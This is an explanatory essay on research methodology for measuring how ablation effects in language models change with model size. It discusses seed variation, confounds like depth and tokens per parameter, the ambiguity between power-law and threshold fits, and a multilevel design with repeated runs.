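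In an ablation study, the average effect at a given size can therefore depend on both the share of runs that have the capability and how much the ablation harms those runs. If a run never learned to repeat a sequence, the effect is close to zero because there is no capability to damage, rather than because of redundancy or compensation. Suppose an ablation causes a loss of 2 logits in every successful run, and that 30% of small runs and all large runs succeed. The average loss is 0.6 logits in the small models and 2.0 in the large ones, even though the ablation harms successful runs equally at both sizes.

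With one run per size, such a capability can appear to arrive suddenly even when the share of runs that learn it grows gradually. Suppose that 20% of small runs, 50% of medium runs and 80% of large runs learn a task, and that successful runs score 90% while the rest score 5%. The average scores rise smoothly, from 22% to 48% to 73%. But a researcher with one run per size will see a single jump from 5% to 90% in 64% of cases, no change in 16%, and a drop from one size to the next larger one in the remaining 20%.

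*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models on addition and tested them on longer numbers than those in their training data. At many model sizes, the scores formed two clusters, one high and one low. The same kind of model could produce either a smooth scaling curve or an abrupt one, depending on which fixed seed was used.

### What else changes with size

Models that differ in parameter count always differ in something else too. Training every Pythia model on the same 300 billion tokens holds the data constant, but the number of tokens per parameter falls from about 4,300 in Pythia-70M to 25 in Pythia-12B. By this measure, larger Pythia models are less thoroughly trained. A trend across the family could therefore come from model size or from tokens per parameter, and comparing final checkpoints can't separate the two.

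In *Copying Before Suppression*, the lowest point came at step 2,000 in Pythia-160M and 410M and at step 1,000 in 1B. By then the models had seen about 26, 10 and 2 tokens per parameter, respectively. Choosing snapshots by behaviour makes sense for studying that phase, but it adds another difference between the models besides size.

Depth may matter more than parameter count in this experiment. The change shrinks each time the number of layers increases, from 1.81 logits with 6 layers to 0.77 with 12, 0.49 with 16, and 0.37 and 0.15 in the two models with 24. Its correlation with the logarithm of depth is −0.97, which passes the threshold for five models. The changes rise and fall when the models are ordered by parameter count, and Pythia-1B looks out of place in that order because it has fewer layers than the smaller Pythia-410M.

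This pattern is weak evidence because it was found after looking at five values, with several other features available to try, and it weakens to about −0.53 when the changes are divided by the baselines. It does show that an apparent effect of size could be due to something else, such as depth. Comparing new models with the same number of parameters but different depths would test this directly.

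Distillation also complicates the comparison, because the distilled GPT-2 and the two smallest Llama 3.2 models were trained partly to imitate the larger models they are compared with.

Companies that train large models try to hold some of these factors constant. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes how the company tested changes to its training recipe on a series of models, from about 300 million to 6 billion active parameters, before training its 23-billion-parameter target. (Active parameters are the ones a model uses on each token. Beam, like OLMoE, uses only some of its parameters at a time.) These smaller models all had the same number of training tokens per active parameter and the same ratio of width to depth. The company also shrank their datasets so that each model repeated its data about as often as the target would.

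In this report, ablations are experiments that change how a model is trained, not experiments that disable parts of a trained model. The controls would be just as useful for experiments that disable parts. But a family of models of different sizes can't hold both the total number of training tokens and the number of tokens per parameter constant.

### Thresholds and power laws

Researchers often want to know the shape of a trend as well as its direction, but three model sizes are too few to distinguish a power law from a threshold. Under a power law, the effect changes by the same factor each time the model grows tenfold, possibly with a constant added. With a threshold, the effect stays low up to some size and then moves to a new level. These two shapes imply very different effects in larger models.

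Suppose an ablation costs 0.2 logits in a model with 0.1 billion parameters, 0.3 in one with 1 billion and 0.9 in one with 10 billion. With $N$ in billions, both of these curves fit to two decimal places:

$$E_{\text{power}} = 0.18 + 0.12\,N^{0.778}$$

$$E_{\text{threshold}} = 0.199 + \frac{0.746}{1+(2.52/N)^2}$$

For a model with 100 billion parameters, the power law predicts a loss of 4.5 logits and the threshold curve predicts 0.94. The power law has three adjustable numbers and the threshold curve has four, so both should be expected to fit three points, and measuring the three losses more precisely wouldn't help us choose between them.

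Gupta and colleagues' data cover six models, enough to compare two descriptions of the trend. A straight line in log model size accounts for 78% of the variation between models in the share of damage that reaches the output. A single step between 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters accounts for 95%, but its position was chosen to fit the data. Each value comes from a single run, so a smooth curve with ordinary variation between runs could also produce a gap between those sizes.

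There is reason to be careful about that gap, because the step seems to occur right next to a run that others have found unusual. *A Hitchhiker's Guide to Scaling Law Estimation* (Choshen, Zhang and Andreas, 2025) reports that including Pythia-2.8B can worsen predictions for the rest of the family. Those predictions concern loss on ordinary text, which may be unrelated to IOI. Pythia-6.9B and 12B also behave like 2.8B in the ablations, so the step doesn't depend on that model alone.

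### Predicting a size left out of the fit

Choshen and colleagues studied how well scaling laws predict, using 485 models from more than 40 families. Most of the laws they fitted have the form

$$\hat L = e^{E} + \frac{e^{A}}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{e^{B}}{D^{\beta}}$$

where $\hat L$ is the predicted loss, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training tokens. The other five letters are numbers to estimate. For each family, they left out the largest size, fitted the law to the others, and measured how far the prediction was from the actual loss.

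The best predictions were typically off by about 4%, roughly as much as the loss can vary between runs that differ only in their random starting point. Assuming that the largest model would do no better than the smaller ones gave an average error of 18%, so the scaling laws were useful. Choshen and colleagues call five models "a safe bet" and say that more would make the results more robust. A single odd model can still make a fit inaccurate, and checking the fit on the smaller models did not reveal which one was odd.

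The same test applies to the five-size replacement study. A straight line in log size, fitted to the four smaller models, predicts that the replacement will lower Pythia-1.4B's logit difference by 0.05. A power law predicts a gain of 0.20. The actual gain is 0.37. Assuming that Pythia-1.4B responds exactly like Pythia-1B gives a gain of 0.49, which is closer than either prediction. On this evidence, the fitted trends have no predictive value, regardless of their correlations.

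Five models are probably too few to show how ablation effects in general change with size. Loss on ordinary text is an average over very many predictions, and it falls smoothly with size in nearly every family. The ablation results from Pythia are much more irregular, and they depend on choices that measuring loss doesn't involve, such as the matching rule and the replacement value.

Choshen and colleagues also found that including snapshots from the middle of training made their predictions much better, as long as they dropped the earliest ones. This method is harder to apply to an ablation study, because an ablation's effect can change during training. In Pythia-160M, replacing the residual stream at the second "John" improves the logit difference by 0.95 at the model's lowest point and reduces it by 4.12 at the end of training. Intermediate snapshots would show how the role of that information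 changes, but because they all come from the same run, they would add measurements without adding models.

Extrapolation gets riskier as the gap in model size grows. In one experiment, Choshen and colleagues predicted the loss of the 175-billion-parameter OPT from a single smaller OPT model, taking the effect of size from a law fitted to other models. The error was 15% when they started from the 30-billion-parameter model and 37% when they started from the one with 8.7 billion. Reflection AI reports that its final model matched the loss predicted from its more controlled ladder. That model was about four times the size of the largest one on the ladder, and the company trained them all with the same recipe.

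### A better design

To establish how an ablation's effect scales, a study would need several runs at some of its model sizes. With only one run per size, an apparent bend in the curve could be the result of an unusual run. Choshen and colleagues seem to advise the opposite. They call it wasteful to train every model several times, and recommend using the budget to train more sizes, each with a different seed.

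Training a model at a new size is better for predicting the loss of one large model, because it provides information about both the curve and the random variation. Repeating runs at the same size is better for explaining why Pythia-410M differs from Pythia-1B, because that requires knowing how much two runs of Pythia-410M differ. A sensible compromise is to repeat runs at small sizes, where they take less compute, and to use single runs at larger ones. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so ten runs of Pythia-160M take a little over half as much as one run of Pythia-2.8B. *PolyPythias* already covers fifty runs and provides about 7,000 new snapshots.

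The weakness of this compromise is that the repeated runs stop at 410 million parameters. Reflection AI found little signal in models with fewer than 0.5 billion active parameters when it tested changes to its recipe. If the same holds for ablations, researchers can measure variation between runs only at the sizes that reveal least about large models. That variation could also grow or shrink with size, and there is no public set of repeated Pythia runs near the step that Gupta and colleagues found.

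The analysis should keep the levels of variation apart. A multilevel model does this by giving each level its own term. For prompt $i$, training run $j$ and family $k$, the ablation effect could be

$$E_{ijk} = \alpha + (\beta + b_k)\log N_{jk} + f_k + v_{jk} + p_i + \varepsilon_{ijk}$$

Here $\beta$ is the average trend with size, and $b_k$ is how much the trend in family $k$ departs from it. The terms $f_k$, $v_{jk}$ and $p_i$ are the overall differences between families, between runs and between prompts, and $\varepsilon_{ijk}$ is the residual. The standard error of $\beta$ depends mostly on the number of runs and families, so adding ten thousand prompts barely reduces it. Rivière and Trott used a simple version with a separate baseline for each seed of Pythia-14M, but they applied it to performance over training, not to ablation effects.

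Several families are necessary because one family provides only one value of $b_k$. The results of the 17-model audit would have suggested opposite trends in parts of Qwen3 and Llama. Two or three families are enough to reveal such a conflict but too few to estimate how much trends vary between families in general. The families should also differ in training data. In *Copying Before Suppression*, small models of a single size temporarily fell below chance when 5% or 15% of their training sequences were examples of the task. At 30%, they were already above chance at the first measurement after training began. A difference in data can therefore look like a difference in development, even when model size is the same.

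Finally, the researchers should leave out at least one size, preferably the largest, and publish a prediction for it before running the ablation. The prediction should include an interval that accounts for variation between runs, and it should have to beat the guess that the largest model will behave like the next largest. Reflection AI applies a similar rule to its own training experiments, treating changes in efficiency of less than 5% as noise from seeds and sampling.

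### How far up the comparisons go

Published ablation comparisons cover models of up to roughly 100 billion parameters. The largest model in the audit by Wu and colleagues has 72 billion, and *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* includes one with 123 billion. The studies that trace damage and repair head by head use much smaller models, up to the 12-billion-parameter Pythia.

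Larger models with open weights exist, such as Beam, which has 501.3 billion parameters. Anyone with enough hardware could ablate parts of it, though storing the weights at 16 bits each takes about a terabyte of memory. Where such a model belongs on a graph of size is less clear. Beam uses 23.4 billion parameters per token, so it is about seven times as large as Qwen2.5-72B by total parameters but about a third as large by parameters used per token. In most of its layers, each token passes through 8 of 256 expert blocks, and removing one of the other 248 has no direct effect on that token.

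Outside researchers cannot run ablations on closed models because they need access to the model's activations. A company that sells access to a model normally returns only its text, sometimes with the probabilities of a few tokens. Companies can run ablations on their own models, as DeepMind did with two sizes of Chinchilla. But a result can count towards a scaling trend only if the company also discloses the model's parameter count, and many companies no longer do.
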